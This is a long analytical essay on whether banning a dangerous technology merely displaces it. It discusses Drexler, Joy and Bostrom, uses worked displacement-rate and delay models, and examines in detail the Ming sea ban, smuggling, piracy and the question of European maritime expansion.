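# Does Restricting a Dangerous Technology Only Move It Elsewhere? The Historical Evidence

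## The claim that a banned technology moves elsewhere, and how to test it

Governments, companies and scientists sometimes decide against developing a technology they consider dangerous, or stop developing one they already have. Italy banned nuclear power. The United States gave up biological weapons, and most states that began or considered a nuclear weapons programme dropped it. Critics of such decisions usually reply that others will build the technology anyway, perhaps with less care, and that the country that held back will only lose influence over it. The same reasoning appears in accounts of China's withdrawal from the sea in the fifteenth century and in current arguments about artificial intelligence.

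The claim that a banned technology moves elsewhere combines several predictions. A ban may send researchers and money abroad. It may leave foreign work unchanged because foreign laboratories were already doing it. It may delay the first success anywhere, or persuade other countries to stop as well. There are possible historical examples of each outcome, so a list of examples settles little until it is clear which prediction each one bears on.

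A restriction is any law, order, funding rule or voluntary decision that stops or reduces work on a technology in one place. Restraint is a decision, made alone or with others, not to develop or use a technology that one could pursue. Judging the effect of either requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without it, and most of the difficulty in the subject comes from making that estimate.

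### Drexler's argument and the replies to it

The mathematician John von Neumann gave an early version of the argument in a 1955 article, "Can We Survive Technology?", which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes. He wrote that inhibiting particular harmful technologies would not end the danger, because technologies and the sciences behind them are too intertwined to separate, and that only ending all technological progress would work in the long run. His evidence was military secrecy, which in his view had kept classified science apart from open science for only "perhaps half a decade" at a time. He expected any division into useful and harmful subjects to dissolve within ten years. These claims are about how long a restriction lasts, and a delay of five or ten years may be worth having.

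In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler considered, one by one, the ways of stopping nanotechnology, by which he meant building things atom by atom with molecular machines he called assemblers. His greatest fear was that someone would make replicators, machines that can copy themselves. He expected some "leading force", presumably controlled by a government or a group of governments, to develop assemblers first and gain an overwhelming military advantage, and he cared most about who that would be.

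An individual scientist can refuse to take part. But Drexler observed that most people already refrain, since they are not researchers, and that in a diverse world "others will carry the work forward".

Drexler granted that a political movement might win a law suppressing research in a city, a country or even an alliance. But he argued that such a movement can succeed only where the people hold power, so its greatest possible success would let "a more repressive state" take the lead, which he thought worse than failure. Stopping one programme in a worldwide race, unlike stopping a local polluter, would leave the danger in place and change who controls it. He saw some sense in unilateral nuclear disarmament, because nuclear weapons can smash armies and spread terror but can't occupy territory or govern people, which gives nonviolent resistance a chance. An aggressive state with replicators,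 however, could rule or exterminate a population directly.

A verifiable worldwide ban would avoid that trouble, and Drexler called it a more promising approach. He still expected it to fail, partly because nobody could say where to stop. Nuclear weapons require certain isotopes of rare metals, so the work is distinct from other industry and negotiators can define what they are banning. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with its own medical, military and economic benefits, and "no line defines a natural stopping point". He also thought a ban would be hard to verify. Reactors and weapons systems are large, so inspectors can limit the size of a secret force. Dangerous replicators would be microscopic and AI software would be intangible, so no government could be sure that some foreign laboratory was not on the verge of a breakthrough.

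Drexler dismissed the remaining option, conquest, which would require a state to occupy hostile nuclear powers, then suppress its own research and monitor the whole world indefinitely. He had also considered secrecy, including destroying the records of how the first assemblers were developed. He concluded that secrecy could only delay independent development, since stopping it for good would require "universal policing on a totalitarian scale."

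He still saw a use for opposition, which makes his position much more moderate than the slogan that others will build it anyway. He wanted the democracies to keep their lead and use it to build "active shields", automated defences against replicators. Activists could help through "selective, intelligently targeted delay", which would postpone threats until the defences were ready.

Drexler's argument does not depend on a ban moving work elsewhere, because his repressive state need only continue at its old pace while the democracies stand still. The argument does assume that a rival is already working on the technology or about to start, that the rival would use it worse, and that coming second would be ruinous. The last assumption is specific to the technology he was imagining. He wrote that in the past a country could fall several years behind and keep a rough military balance, but that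 with replicators a lag of one day might be fatal. Few of the technologies that countries have restricted make coming second so dangerous.

Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had worked on the ideas behind Java, reread Drexler's book in the late 1990s and drew a different lesson. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Wired, 2000) rejects the shields because a defence powerful enough to stop replicators could attack the living world like an autoimmune disease. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment", Joy wrote, by which he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous, if necessary by not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

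Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which the United States took alone and without preconditions. Such weapons took enormous effort to create but would be easy for hostile states or terrorists to copy, so the country was safer not creating them. This is central to Joy's disagreement with Drexler, who pictured a leader whose rivals would develop the technology by themselves. Where copying is much easier than inventing, the leader's own programme arms its rivals, and stopping it slows them too. But *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, cites Soviet biological weapons research as the best example of a government secretly doing what people widely regard as unethical.

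Drexler and Joy disagreed less about verification than their conclusions suggest. Joy agreed that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics do not divide cleanly into commercial and military uses, and he held that verification gets proportionally harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Drexler concluded that a worldwide ban was almost impossible to negotiate and enforce, while Joy concluded that it would take an inspection regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. Joy's regime would also need new protection for trade secrets, and scientists would have to be willing to report violations despite serious personal consequences. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. Neither man could test his conclusion because the technologies in question did not yet exist.

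The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more general reason to think restriction futile. His "technological completion conjecture", proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compared research to pouring sand into a large box. Where one pours affects where the piles rise first and how fast, but the box eventually fills if the pouring continues. On this view, researchers reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general progress makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort suffices.

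Bostrom did not present the conjecture as certain. It would be false if some capability were physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or if people could develop a certain technology but never did. Even if it is true, it covers only whether a technology eventually arrives, not when or where. Bostrom allowed that a rerun of history might have put the Industrial Revolution in another country and another century, and that people may obtain a capability without ever using it. He also wrote that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and institutions in place at the time. The conjecture is therefore consistent both with a ban that delays a weapon by two hundred years and moves no work abroad, and with one that sends every researcher to a neighbouring country within a month. No historical episode can refute it, because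 any technology that nobody has built may still be built later.

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and technology, responds to this claim with historical examples in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He writes that states have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust". Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb, with some 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, was never built. A Soviet committee cancelled an early national computer network. Many people at the time had thought such projects inevitable. Maas argues that his list is probably too short, because abandoned technologies leave little evidence.

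### What can happen abroad after a ban

Suppose one country closes its laboratories for a dangerous line of research, and ten years later a second country has a thriving programme. Displacement is the part of the second country's work that exists because of the closure, for example because it hired the dismissed scientists or founded an institute to serve a market the first country had left. Parallel development is the part that would have existed anyway. Inspecting the laboratories would not distinguish the two, because the difference depends on what would have happened without the closure.

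They are easy to confuse because a foreign programme looks like proof of the objection whatever its origin. AI Impacts notes that people in France accept nuclear power stations far more readily than people in Italy do. A French reactor is evidence of displacement only if the Italian ban helped cause its construction. If France would have built it anyway, the ban displaced nothing, though fallout from an accident could still reach Italy.

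Delay is how long a restriction postpones the technology's first arrival anywhere in the world. A restriction can cause both delay and displacement, as when dismissed scientists restart their work abroad but lose six years in the move. It can also cause neither, if a foreign laboratory was ahead all along.

Restricting a technology in one country sometimes reduces work on it abroad, which is the opposite of displacement. A second country closes its laboratories, or never opens them, because the first one stopped. This shared restraint may come about by treaty, by imitation, or because the second country's programme existed only to match the first's. Joy relied on this outcome, and a critic who looks only for work that moved will miss it.

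### The displacement rate

The displacement rate measures the first of these possibilities. It is the extra work a restriction causes elsewhere, divided by the work it prevents at home. A rate of 0 means nothing moved, a rate of 1 means every unit lost at home reappears abroad, and a negative rate means other countries cut back too.

In an invented example, a country has 60 units of work on a technology, where a unit could be one research team. The country bans the technology, and its work falls to 10 units. Without the ban, it would have stayed at 60. Work abroad starts at 40 units and would have grown to 45 without the ban. With the ban, it grows to 60.

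| | Before the ban | Later, without the ban | Later, with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at home | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Work abroad | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 105 | 70 |

The ban prevented 50 units at home and caused 15 abroad, the difference between 60 and 45. The displacement rate is 15/50, or 0.3. Someone who compared the years before and after the ban would see foreign work rise from 40 to 60, attribute all 20 units to the ban and report a rate of 0.4. The extra 0.1 is parallel development counted as displacement. This error increases with the field's growth rate, and for a young technology growing rapidly everywhere, it could be far larger than the true rate. In a declining field, the same comparison understates displacement. If foreign work had been about to shrink to 30 and the ban held it at 40, a before-and-after comparison would show no displacement when the true rate was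 0.2.

Economists studying climate policy call the same problem carbon leakage. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in IPCC (2007), defined leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. A definition from the panel's 2014 report, reproduced in *leakage effect*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental biodiversity platform IPBES, adds that the reduction must be measured against a baseline. The baseline matters for the same reason as the 45 in the table.

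The climate literature also shows that displacement can happen even if nobody moves. A country that taxes fuel may drive its factories abroad, but it also buys less fuel on the world market, which lowers the price and leads others to burn more. Restricting research could have a similar effect by reducing domestic demand for specialised equipment and trained people, so that foreign laboratories can buy the equipment and hire the people for less.

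Estimates of leakage vary widely. One modelling study that the IPCC cites gives global rates between 25% and 130%, depending on assumptions about production and competition. A rate above 100% would mean that action in one region raised the world total. The panel mentions other studies whose real-world conditions make such outcomes unlikely. Since a single model gives such a wide range, confident rates would be hard to justify for fifteenth-century shipping or twentieth-century weapons, where the data are far poorer.

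Unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, which does the same harm wherever it is emitted, a research programme may be more dangerous in one place than in another, because the staff have less experience or the government is more aggressive. Let r be the danger of a unit of displaced work divided by the danger of a unit of the home work it replaces. In the example, the ban removes 50 units of danger at home and adds 15r abroad, so total danger falls only if 0.3r is below 1, or r is below about 3.3. If displaced work is twice as dangerous, danger falls by 20 units. If it is four times as dangerous, danger rises by 10 units and the critics are right, even though total work has dropped by a third.

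An error in the displacement rate can therefore reverse the conclusion about whether a ban reduced danger. If r is 3, multiplying it by the true rate of 0.3 gives 0.9, which means the ban reduces danger, but using the before-and-after rate of 0.4 gives 1.2, and the ban appears to have increased it.

This arithmetic treats danger as something that adds up unit by unit, which suits laboratory accidents or reactor waste. It fits Drexler's fear badly, because for him the danger lay in a single event, the moment when somebody first succeeded. Assessing that danger requires a model of timing.

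### How much delay one country can cause

Suppose several developers are independently trying to develop the same technology, and each has a constant chance of succeeding in any year. If we treat these chances as steady rates, they add up, and the average number of years until one developer succeeds is 1 divided by their sum.

Five developers with a rate of 0.05 per year each have a combined rate of 0.25, so the expected wait is 4 years (about 4.4 if counted in whole years). If one of them stops, the combined rate falls to 0.20 and the expected wait rises to 5 years. The restriction delays the technology by only one year on average, so the claim that the others would have built it anyway is nearly right.

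Now suppose one leader has a rate of 0.20 and four followers have rates of 0.0125 each. The combined rate is again 0.25 and the expected wait is again 4 years, so the two races look the same from outside. But if the leader stops, the combined rate falls to 0.05 and the expected wait rises to 20 years. The wait is 10 years if the followers respond by doubling their effort, and 40 years if they halve it.

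| Situation | Combined yearly rate | Expected wait | Chance that someone succeeds within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal developers | 0.25 | 4 years | 92% |
| One of the five stops | 0.20 | 5 years | 86% |
| One leader and four followers | 0.25 | 4 years | 92% |
| Leader stops, followers unchanged | 0.05 | 20 years | 39% |
| Leader stops, followers double their effort | 0.10 | 10 years | 63% |
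| Leader stops, followers halve their effort | 0.025 | 40 years | 22% |

How much a country can delay a technology by leaving the race therefore depends mainly on its share of the total chance, rather than on the number of countries racing. Displacement shortens the delay but may not cancel it. If the followers double their effort, they add 0.05 to replace the leader's 0.20, a displacement rate of 0.25, and the technology still arrives six years later than if the leader had stayed. They would have to multiply their effort by five to cancel the delay.

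The same model illustrates Drexler's worry. While the leader is in the race, it has an 80% chance of being first, and the chance that a follower gets there first within ten years is about 18%. Once the leader stops, only a follower can succeed, and that chance rises to 39%. So the restriction cuts the chance that the technology exists in ten years from 92% to 39%, but doubles the chance that a less welcome developer has it first. Someone who accepts every number in the table will favour the restriction if they fear the technology in any hands, but may not if they mainly fear it in the wrong hands.

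The basic model assumes that one developer's chance of success does not depend on what the others are doing, which is rarely true. Followers read the leader's papers, copy its products and hire its staff, so they may slow down when the leader stops, as Joy's reasoning about biological weapons would suggest. A rival that was working only because it feared the leader may lose its reason to continue. Followers may instead speed up, because they can hire the experts the leader dismissed and have a better chance of winning. The rows for halved and doubled effort roughly represent these reactions. They differ by a factor of four, which is a fair measure of how much the result depends on reactions the basic model leaves out.

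*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries competing in advanced AI, where the follower relies on the leader's knowledge. It finds that when the leader pauses, knowledge spreads to the follower more slowly as the gap narrows, so catching up takes longer than the size of the lead alone would suggest. This gives the leader more time to pause, but that time is still limited. The result comes from a model, and it would not hold for a follower that had never relied on the leader's knowledge.

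A constant yearly chance is also a simplification, because developers improve with experience and restrictions limit how much they get. According to AI Impacts, each doubling of total nuclear power capacity at first cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers learned more slowly how to build them cheaply and safely. If builders in different countries learn from one another, restricting use in one country can slow the technology in all of them. Developers may also be stuck on the same unsolved problem. If all five are trying the same solution to it, losing one delays the technology by even less than the single year in the table.

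### The cases that nobody remembers

Estimating the values in these formulas requires historical cases, and the ones that come to mind are a biased sample. Historians write about a weapon that one country renounced and a rival built, and perhaps used, but they have little to write about when nobody built it. Maas observes that new weapons and failures of arms control "loom particularly large in historical memory", while proposals that came to nothing survive as footnotes. Some left no public documents, and others are so absent from modern life that nobody thinks of them as having been serious options.

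A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. If leading countries gave up twenty technologies, and others later built ten of them while nobody built the other ten, restraint failed half the time. But if historians know of nine of the technologies that were built and only three of those that were not, they will conclude that restraint failed in nine cases out of twelve, or 75% of the time.

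Yet some of the ten unbuilt technologies may never have been workable. Abandoning a design because it cannot work is not restraint, and no rival would have gained by picking it up. Counting such projects makes restraint look more effective than it was, just as counting only famous weapons makes it look less effective. If four of the ten were unworkable, restraint failed in ten of the remaining sixteen cases, or about 63%.

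Maas concedes that in some of his cases the sponsors seem to have judged the project unworkable, too costly or redundant, and that in others the cause was political instability or institutional infighting. He finds genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only a few. He warns that observers tend to assume after the fact that a project was unworkable, reasoning that a state would surely have raced for the technology had it seen a chance. The warning is fair, but it doesn't show that the assumption is wrong in any particular case. Some of his cases are also doubtful. He attributes the decline of the early electric car to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Weak batteries explain the decline at least as well, and if they were the cause, the case has no bearing on restraint.

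AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. These cases also go into a wider collection, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, which requires only that someone seemingly had a large incentive and did not act on it. The project's stricter test excludes designs that were merely bad. It also excludes restraint from self-interest, such as the American renunciation of biological weapons as Joy explains it, even though a self-interested ban is as informative about displacement as an altruistic one.

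Even the cases that AI Impacts has studied closely leave doubt about who was tempted. It estimates that artificially cooling the planet might bring benefits of 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year at a thousandth of the cost. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month sooner. The potential gains to the world were huge, but no single company or government would have captured more than part of them. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. Restraint by an actor with little to gain is weak evidence of what a strongly tempted rival would do.

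If a technology was never built, we may never know whether it could have worked. The only conclusive proof is that somebody later made it work, and then it counts as a technology that restraint failed to stop. This problem doesn't arise when a country had a working technology and then gave it up. We know that China could have kept sending fleets across the Indian Ocean, for example, because it had already done so.

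## China's withdrawal from the sea and what its own sailors did

The Ming dynasty, which ruled China from 1368 to 1644, restricted seafaring in two separate ways. Its founder banned private overseas trade in 1371, a policy known as the *haijin*, or "sea ban". The court later ended its own long-distance expeditions, the treasure voyages, which the admiral Zheng He led between 1405 and 1433. The popular story merges these two policies into one, in which China sent great fleets across the Indian Ocean, then turned inward and outlawed large ships. In fact, the ban was already 34 years old when the first of these fleets sailed, and it lasted for more than a century after the final voyage.

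Ending the voyages closed a state programme that nobody outside the government had the money or motive to continue. The sea ban, however, applied to merchants and sailors who lived by trade, and many of them kept trading illegally.

### The dates and the decrees against large ships

The Hongwu emperor, who founded the Ming dynasty, had encouraged foreign trade for its revenue before he took the throne. As emperor he faced Japanese pirates, and followers of his defeated rivals had fled to sea and joined them. *Isolation, Neglect, and Decay* (2019), a study of Ming coastal policy, quotes his 1371 order forbidding anyone living on the coast to go to sea. *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China* (Kung and Ma, 2014) dates the ban to 1368, the dynasty's first year. Legal trade now had to go through tribute missions, in which foreign envoys brought gifts to the emperor and received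 Chinese goods in return.

The third Ming ruler, the Yongle emperor, launched the treasure voyages partly to bring overseas trade under government control. For a time, the ban served the same purpose by suppressing private competitors while the voyages expanded the state's trade.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1371 | The Hongwu emperor forbids coastal residents to go to sea |
| 1381 | He forbids sea fishing in Zhejiang and Fujian |
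| 1384 | The court closes its maritime trade offices at Ningbo, Quanzhou and Guangzhou |
| 1405–1433 | Zheng He leads the treasure voyages |
| 1449 | Mongols capture the emperor at Tumu |
| 1457–1464 | An edict forbids private building of ocean-going ships |
| 1523 | Rival Japanese missions fight at Ningbo, and the court suspends trade with Japan |
| 1525 | The court issues a further maritime ban |
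| 1548–1549 | Ming forces attack the smuggling ports |
| 1567 | The court licenses private trade with every country except Japan |

Popular histories often say that by about 1500 anyone who built a ship with more than two masts faced the death penalty. They usually cite no Ming document, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed. *Isolation, Neglect, and Decay* mentions a ban of 1525 and quotes an edict of 1457–1464. The claim may be a distorted version of a rule like that edict. The edict concerned private ships and came at least 24 years after the last treasure voyage, so it can't have ended the voyages.

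These orders also failed to rid the coast of seagoing ships. Local officials often took part in the illegal trade, and the court left many enforcement posts vacant. During the 1520s the emperor rejected proposals to stop smuggling because they came from officials who had opposed him in a dispute over court ritual. In 1540 a group of merchants could still build large seagoing junks in Guangdong, and in 1548 and 1549 Ming forces scuttled more than 1,200 illegal boats.

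### Why the court stopped the voyages

The voyages were expensive and earned little. They brought foreign envoys to China, and the court had to house them, escort them to the capital and back, and give them presents. Over the course of the dynasty, these costs outweighed whatever profit the government made from tribute trade. The Yongle emperor, who wanted foreign rulers to acknowledge him, accepted the loss. After he died in 1424, his successor halted the voyages, and only one more expedition sailed, from 1431 to 1433.

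That timing also supports an explanation based on court politics. Zheng He was a eunuch, and the palace eunuchs who ran the voyages competed for influence with civil officials, many of whom thought the expeditions wasteful. A change of emperor could shift influence from one group to the other. This explanation overlaps with the one based on cost, since cost was the officials' best argument against the voyages.

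The northern frontier explains why the voyages never resumed better than it explains why they stopped. The capture of the emperor at Tumu, sixteen years after the last fleet returned, encouraged further Mongol attacks, and the court moved resources from the sea to the north. But the Mongols were already a threat in Zheng He's time, and defending against them competed with the navy for money.

Kung and Ma report that some historians attribute the sea ban to a Confucian preference for farming over commerce, while others think the emperor wanted to prevent unrest from contact between coastal people and foreigners. Hostility to merchants may help explain the ban, but it does not explain the end of the voyages well, because a ruler who distrusted private merchants had a reason to keep trade in state hands. Most plausibly, later emperors had less use for the prestige the voyages brought, and the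 northern army had a stronger claim on the money.

None of these explanations involves fear of a dangerous technology. The Ming court feared people who might use ships against it, including pirates, rebels and foreign spies. The Hongwu emperor barred the Sumatran state of Srivijaya from trading because he suspected it of spying. The government did restrict a technology when it forbade private shipyards to build ocean-going vessels, but it did so to stop smuggling, and it kept its own warships.

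The episode is much better evidence of what skilled people do when their government outlaws their work than of whether a country can safely give up a weapon that others are racing to build. It is weak evidence on the second question because China did not renounce the treasure fleets out of fear that they would endanger the world, and no known rival was about to launch one.

### The smuggling ports

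Private trade was booming by the late 1430s, only a few years after the last treasure voyage, with the tacit consent of local officials. The navy had also become less able to stop it. Between 1435 and 1449 the government withdrew its coastal patrols and island bases, officially because supplying them burdened the local population. The boom may therefore reflect weaker enforcement as well as merchants taking over the business the state had abandoned.

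In the sixteenth century, foreign demand made smuggling far more profitable. Japan could send tribute missions only once every ten years, and even this trade stopped after two Japanese delegations fought over the right to present tribute at Ningbo in 1523 and pillaged the city. The Portuguese had reached the coast a decade earlier, but Ming fleets drove them off in 1521 and 1522. Both groups then traded illegally on offshore islands. After silver was discovered in Japan in the 1530s, Japanese buyers could pay with a metal that China badly needed. Kung and Ma report prices from somewhat later, in the 1580s, when raw silk that cost 100 units of silver in the lower Yangzi region sold for 500 in the Philippines.

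By the 1540s more than 130 Chinese merchant groups were active, and at least fourteen major trading bases operated off the coast. The largest was Shuangyu, an island port near Ningbo where Chinese merchants met Japanese and Portuguese traders. Yuegang, near Zhangzhou in Fujian, was another important smuggling port. Other Chinese merchants lived abroad, in Malacca and Patani on the Malay Peninsula and on the Japanese island of Kyushu, because the law barred those who had left from returning.

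Wealthy coastal families supplied the smugglers with ships and resold their goods. The families' relatives and allies in government made the ban very hard to enforce. Zhu Wan, whom the court sent in 1547 to suppress smuggling, called the families "pirates in gowns and caps". His forces destroyed Shuangyu in June 1548 and filled its harbour with stones. The next year he executed 96 captured smugglers without permission, and his enemies used the killings to have him removed.

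### Wang Zhi and the spread of firearms

Wang Zhi, a failed salt merchant from inland China, was one of the men who built large junks in Guangdong in 1540. He carried silk, cotton and saltpetre to Japan and Southeast Asia. In September 1543 he arrived with several Portuguese on Tanegashima, an island south of Kyushu, in one of the first European visits to Japan. Japanese records describe a Chinese scholar named Wufeng, a name Wang used, who communicated with the islanders by writing characters in the sand. He interpreted while the Portuguese explained their matchlock guns to the island's lord.

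Japanese craftsmen soon copied the guns, which spread through a country in civil war long before its rulers limited firearms. Wang, a merchant whom the Ming state had made an outlaw, had helped Japan obtain the guns. Japan did not produce saltpetre, an essential ingredient of gunpowder, so he also sold it saltpetre from China and Siam.

It is less clear how much of this resulted from the ban. The Portuguese had held Malacca since 1511 and were already trading along the Chinese coast, so they would probably have reached Japan soon without Wang. If trade had been legal, more Chinese ships would have sailed to Japan, and some might have carried Portuguese passengers even earlier. The ban more clearly affected who controlled the weapons. Smugglers needed protection from rival gangs and the Ming navy, so they bought Portuguese guns and hired Japanese fighters. The Ming army had also acquired Portuguese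 firearms in the 1520s, but had sent most of them to the northern frontier.

After Shuangyu fell, Wang took over the syndicate that had run much of its trade. He hoped the government would legalise his business, and in 1551 he helped it by defeating a rival pirate and handing him over. The court instead banned even fishing boats from going to sea. Wang received a hundred loads of rice as a reward, threw it into the water, and sent his fleets to loot the coast. In 1553 a Ming fleet drove him to Japan, where several lords protected him. He returned in 1557 to negotiate the opening of trade, but the government imprisoned him the following year and beheaded him in January 1560. While officials held him, they had him help make matchlocks for the Ming army, which led to much wider use of the weapon in China.

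The raids associated with Wang and other leaders peaked in 1555. Chinese sources call the raiders *wokou*, a derogatory term for Japanese pirates, but most of them were Chinese. The official history of the Ming puts the Chinese share at about 70%, while Kung and Ma use court records to put it above 80%. Claims about the size of the organisation are less reliable. Wang supposedly commanded more than 100,000 men, but another account gives him about 2,000 workers at Hirado, his main base in Japan.

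### Kung and Ma's study of the ban and piracy

Observers at the time blamed the ban for the violence. Xu Fuyuan, a governor of Fujian, wrote that "when the market is closed merchants become pirates". Wang Zhi also promised that the raids would end if the government allowed trade with Japan, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

Kung and Ma tested this explanation with data on all 33 coastal prefectures for every year from 1371 to 1640, which gives 8,910 observations. They counted attacks in the *Ming shilu*, the official court chronicle, and defined an attack as pirates using violence to obtain goods in a coastal town. To check their counts, they compared them with a 1934 history compiled from other sources and found a correlation of 0.82.

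If the ban turned merchants into pirates, attacks should have risen more in places with more to trade when the government began to enforce it strictly, which the study dates to 1550. The difference should then have disappeared after legalisation in 1567. The study measures trade potential mainly by whether a prefecture was a silk centre, as 11 of the 33 were. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in attacks on silk centres with the change elsewhere. This removes the effects of lasting differences between prefectures and of shocks that hit the whole coast in the same year.

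From 1550 to 1567, a silk centre suffered about 1.3 more attacks a year than other prefectures, beyond any earlier gap. After 1567 the gap fell by an estimated 1.307 attacks a year, almost exactly reversing the earlier rise of 1.308. The paper's abstract describes the rise as "1.3 times greater", but the estimate is a number of attacks, not a ratio. If there were 30 attacks a year along the coast, and hardly any before 1550, a gap of 1.3 implies about 1.8 attacks a year on each silk centre and 0.5 on each other prefecture, a ratio of nearly four to one.

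A silk centre might also have attracted pirates because it was rich or had more people who could sail. The study therefore predicts where silk production would develop from the share of a prefecture's land with loamy soil, which suits the mulberry trees that feed silkworms. It also controls for how well the land suited grain, since good soil could make a place rich without silk. These estimates are about twice as large, at 2.6 to 3.1 extra attacks a year. Restricting the data to 1522–1572, so that most of the comparison falls within one emperor's reign, gives 1.35.

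The two main alternatives to the study's explanation are growing European demand and Japan's civil war. Controlling for the tonnage of European ships sailing to Asia only lowers the estimate from 10.9 extra attacks per decade to 10.8. Controlling for the start and end of the Japanese civil war has just as little effect.

Japanese silver is a more serious complication. *The rise and fall of the Chinese pirates* attributes the growth of piracy to both the ban and China's shortage of money. Silver made smuggling more valuable, probably most of all in the silk centres, and European tonnage is a poor measure of this effect. But Chinese demand for silver continued after 1567, when the raids collapsed, so silver alone can't explain the pattern. Silver probably raised the value of the trade, and the crackdown then turned the people who depended on it to violence.

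Raids were also one reason for the crackdown. In February 1548, four months before the attack on Shuangyu, about 1,000 raiders in a hundred ships struck Ningbo and Taizhou. In the data, however, silk centres did not begin to suffer more than other places until 1551. The end of the raids is harder to interpret, because Ming armies were defeating the pirates at about the time the court legalised trade. The study controls for the number of naval garrisons in each prefecture, but this would not capture the effect of a successful campaign.

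Even with these doubts, the case strongly supports the critics' argument that displaced activity can be more dangerous than the activity a government restricts. Before the crackdown, officials tolerated an illegal but fairly orderly trade. Afterwards, some of the same merchants raided more than two-thirds of the coastal prefectures, killing and kidnapping people. In *Human Trafficking and Piracy in Early Modern East Asia*, Zurndorfer links the persistence of human trafficking along the coast to the court's economic policies and problems. Nobody can calculate a displacement rate for the trade, though, because the chronicle recorded attacks but not cargoes.

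### The partial legalisation of 1567

Coastal officials had repeatedly asked the court to relax the ban because most people in their districts made their living from the sea. The emperor who had ordered the crackdown died in 1567, and his successor quickly began issuing licences to Chinese junks. Yuegang, which Ming forces had raided in 1549, became the port from which licensed merchants sailed. According to Kung and Ma, pirate attacks fell steeply and stayed low until the dynasty ended in 1644, although the licensing system had broken down by the 1620s.

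Chinese merchants expanded legal trade almost at once, which suggests that the ban had not destroyed their ships, contacts or knowledge of the routes. By the 1580s, Chinese silk provided more than 90% of customs revenue in Manila, the main Asian port for trade across the Pacific.

### Which skills disappeared and which moved

China lost its ability to send very large state fleets across the Indian Ocean. Such expeditions required shipyards, trained crews and a supply system that only the government could pay for, and these did not last long without new orders. The rest of the navy decayed too. The garrison at Dengzhou in Shandong once had 100 warships but had only three at the beginning of the sixteenth century. Fujian had just 68 government warships when the pirate crisis began in the 1540s. The state could still assemble war junks for coastal fighting in an emergency, as it did against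 Wang Zhi in 1553.

The sea ban and the end of the state voyages both contributed to the loss of long-distance seafaring. Without state expeditions there was no customer for the largest ships, and smugglers had little reason to build them. Smugglers preferred shorter routes across the East and South China Seas, where they could avoid patrols and sell at a high profit. Smuggling kept ordinary junk-building and knowledge of the routes to Japan and Southeast Asia alive.

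The organisation of trade was mostly what moved offshore, including its leaders, money and armed protection. A Chinese quarter grew up on Fukue, one of the Japanese islands where Wang had a base. Hung (2025), in *Contributing to Globalisation from the Shadow*, argues that pirates, smugglers and migrant merchants, often without state backing, contributed to early globalisation alongside the formal empires. Much of the move offshore was displacement in the strict sense, since the merchants had set up abroad to escape a Chinese law. It was partly reversible, because many returned to legal business when the law changed.

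Trade with Japan was the main exception. The licences of 1567 still excluded it, so Chinese silk reached Japan through smugglers, Southeast Asian ports and Portuguese ships. Ming officials had let the Portuguese settle at Macao in 1557, after the Portuguese had helped suppress piracy for several years. From there they could carry goods to Japan that Chinese merchants could not legally take, so the restriction gave part of China's trade to a foreign competitor.

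## Whether China's retreat caused European expansion

The Portuguese at Macao profited from trade that Ming law had closed to Chinese merchants. A much larger claim is that Europeans came to dominate the world's oceans because China had withdrawn from them. The economic historian Philip Hoffman (2012) writes in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* that Europeans had conquered about 35% of the globe by 1800. If China's withdrawal caused even a small part of that conquest, it had larger consequences abroad than all but a few acts of restraint.

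Europeans might have acquired ocean-going technology from China after China abandoned it, or they might have sailed anyway and met less resistance in Asia because the Chinese fleets had gone. The geographer Jared Diamond argues instead that one ruler could end China's voyages, while nobody had the power to end Europe's. In his explanation, China's retreat did not cause Europe's expansion.

### Portuguese voyages before 1433

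| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1405 | Zheng He's first treasure fleet leaves China |
| 1415 | Portugal begins its overseas expeditions |
| About 1419 | The Portuguese begin exploring the West African coast systematically |
| 1433 | The last treasure fleet returns |
| 1492 | Columbus reaches the Americas |
| 1497–1498 | Vasco da Gama sails around Africa to India |
| 1511 | The Portuguese take Malacca |
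| 1522 | Juan Sebastián Elcano completes the first voyage around the world |
| 1565 | Spanish galleons are crossing the Pacific regularly between Manila and the Americas |

The Portuguese began their expeditions while China's treasure fleets were still sailing. Macmillan's *Ways of the World*, a history textbook, dates the first expeditions to 1415, 18 years before the last Chinese fleet came home. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) dates the start of systematic exploration in West Africa to about 1419. The Portuguese wanted gold, spices and Christian allies against Muslim powers, and they would have wanted these things whatever the Ming court decided.

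Europeans also had guns before Chinese shipyards closed. Hoffman's estimates of productivity in English and French gunmaking reach back to the late fourteenth century, before Zheng He first sailed. Gunpowder and the compass, Chinese inventions that helped European sailors, had both reached Europe before the treasure voyages began, while China was still active at sea.

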